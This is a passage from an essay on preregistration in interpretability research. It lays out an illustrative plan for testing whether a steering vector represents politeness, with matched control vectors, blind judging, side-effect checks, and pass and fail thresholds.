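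None of these studies compares preregistered interpretability findings with others to see which hold up better. The position paper's evidence that preregistration works comes from research on people, where the case is much stronger for Registered Reports than for ordinary preregistration (see the previous section). Researchers could make a direct comparison by matching preregistered steering studies with others on the same topic, then repeating each study on new prompts and another model. Until someone does this, the main argument for preregistration in interpretability is that it lets readers see failures and changes of plan they would otherwise miss.

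### A preregistration for the politeness vector

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that if researchers set a numerical threshold in advance, they can't quietly weaken a claim that misses it. The following plan sets such thresholds for the theory that a vector represents politeness. The numbers are illustrative, but a real plan would need to be about this specific.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
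| Vector | Average the activation differences over 50 listed pairs of polite and rude prompts, matched for length. |
| Layer and strength | On 100 development prompts, try five layers (from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the network) and four strengths. Choose the most polite combination that keeps at least 95% of answers coherent. If two tie, take the weaker. |
| Test prompts | Use 400 prompts that a colleague writes after registration. Exclude none. |
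| Matched controls | Build 39 vectors of the same length from unrelated pairs, such as cats and dogs. Give each the same search for its best layer and strength. Add a vector built from long and short texts, scaled to change answer length as much as the politeness vector does. |
| Judge | Use a named model from another family. Show it the request and the answer in random order, never the condition. It scores politeness from 1 to 7. Five people, also blind, rate 100 steered and 100 unsteered answers. |
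| Side effects | Ask 760 arithmetic questions and present 760 false statements for the model to correct, each with and without steering. Tolerate a loss of less than three percentage points on each. |
| Record | Publish the plan immediately on a third-party registry, with the code, the vector's hash and a list of all earlier trials. |

The theory passes only if all of these hold:

1. Adding the vector raises politeness, with the whole 95% interval above 0.5 points, and the human ratings also rise.
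2. Subtracting it lowers politeness by at least 0.5 points, judged the same way.
3. Politeness rises in order at one third, two thirds and all of the chosen strength.
4. The vector raises politeness more than every one of the 39 unrelated vectors, and more than twice as much as the length vector.
5. Both side-effect tests show a loss below three points.

Beating all 39 controls gives p = 1/40, or 0.025. Searching for their settings requires 40 × 5 × 4 × 100 = 80,000 answers, about a tenth of the number of scores AxBench collected for each method. If steering changes 8% of answers without doing harm, 760 questions give a 90% chance of passing each side-effect test, and about an 81% chance of passing both if the tests are independent.

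The plan also has to state which results would count against the theory. The claim that this direction represents politeness fails if the whole interval for the rise in politeness is below 0.5 points, or if an unrelated vector raises politeness as much. If the length vector produces at least half the effect, length becomes a serious rival explanation. If the share of false statements the model corrects clearly falls by more than three points, the researcher must give up the claim that the vector represents politeness alone, and can't later redefine politeness to include deference. A result is inconclusive if its interval crosses a pass mark.

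As a positive control, the researcher also prompts the model to be polite. If this doesn't raise the judge's score, the judge can't detect politeness, so the test should give no verdict. It should also give no verdict if more than 5% of the steered answers on the new prompts are incoherent.

The researcher should then repeat the plan, unchanged, on a model released after the registration date, because nobody could have tried the experiment on that model before registering the plan. The layer rule applies to a model of any size because it uses fractions of the network's depth.
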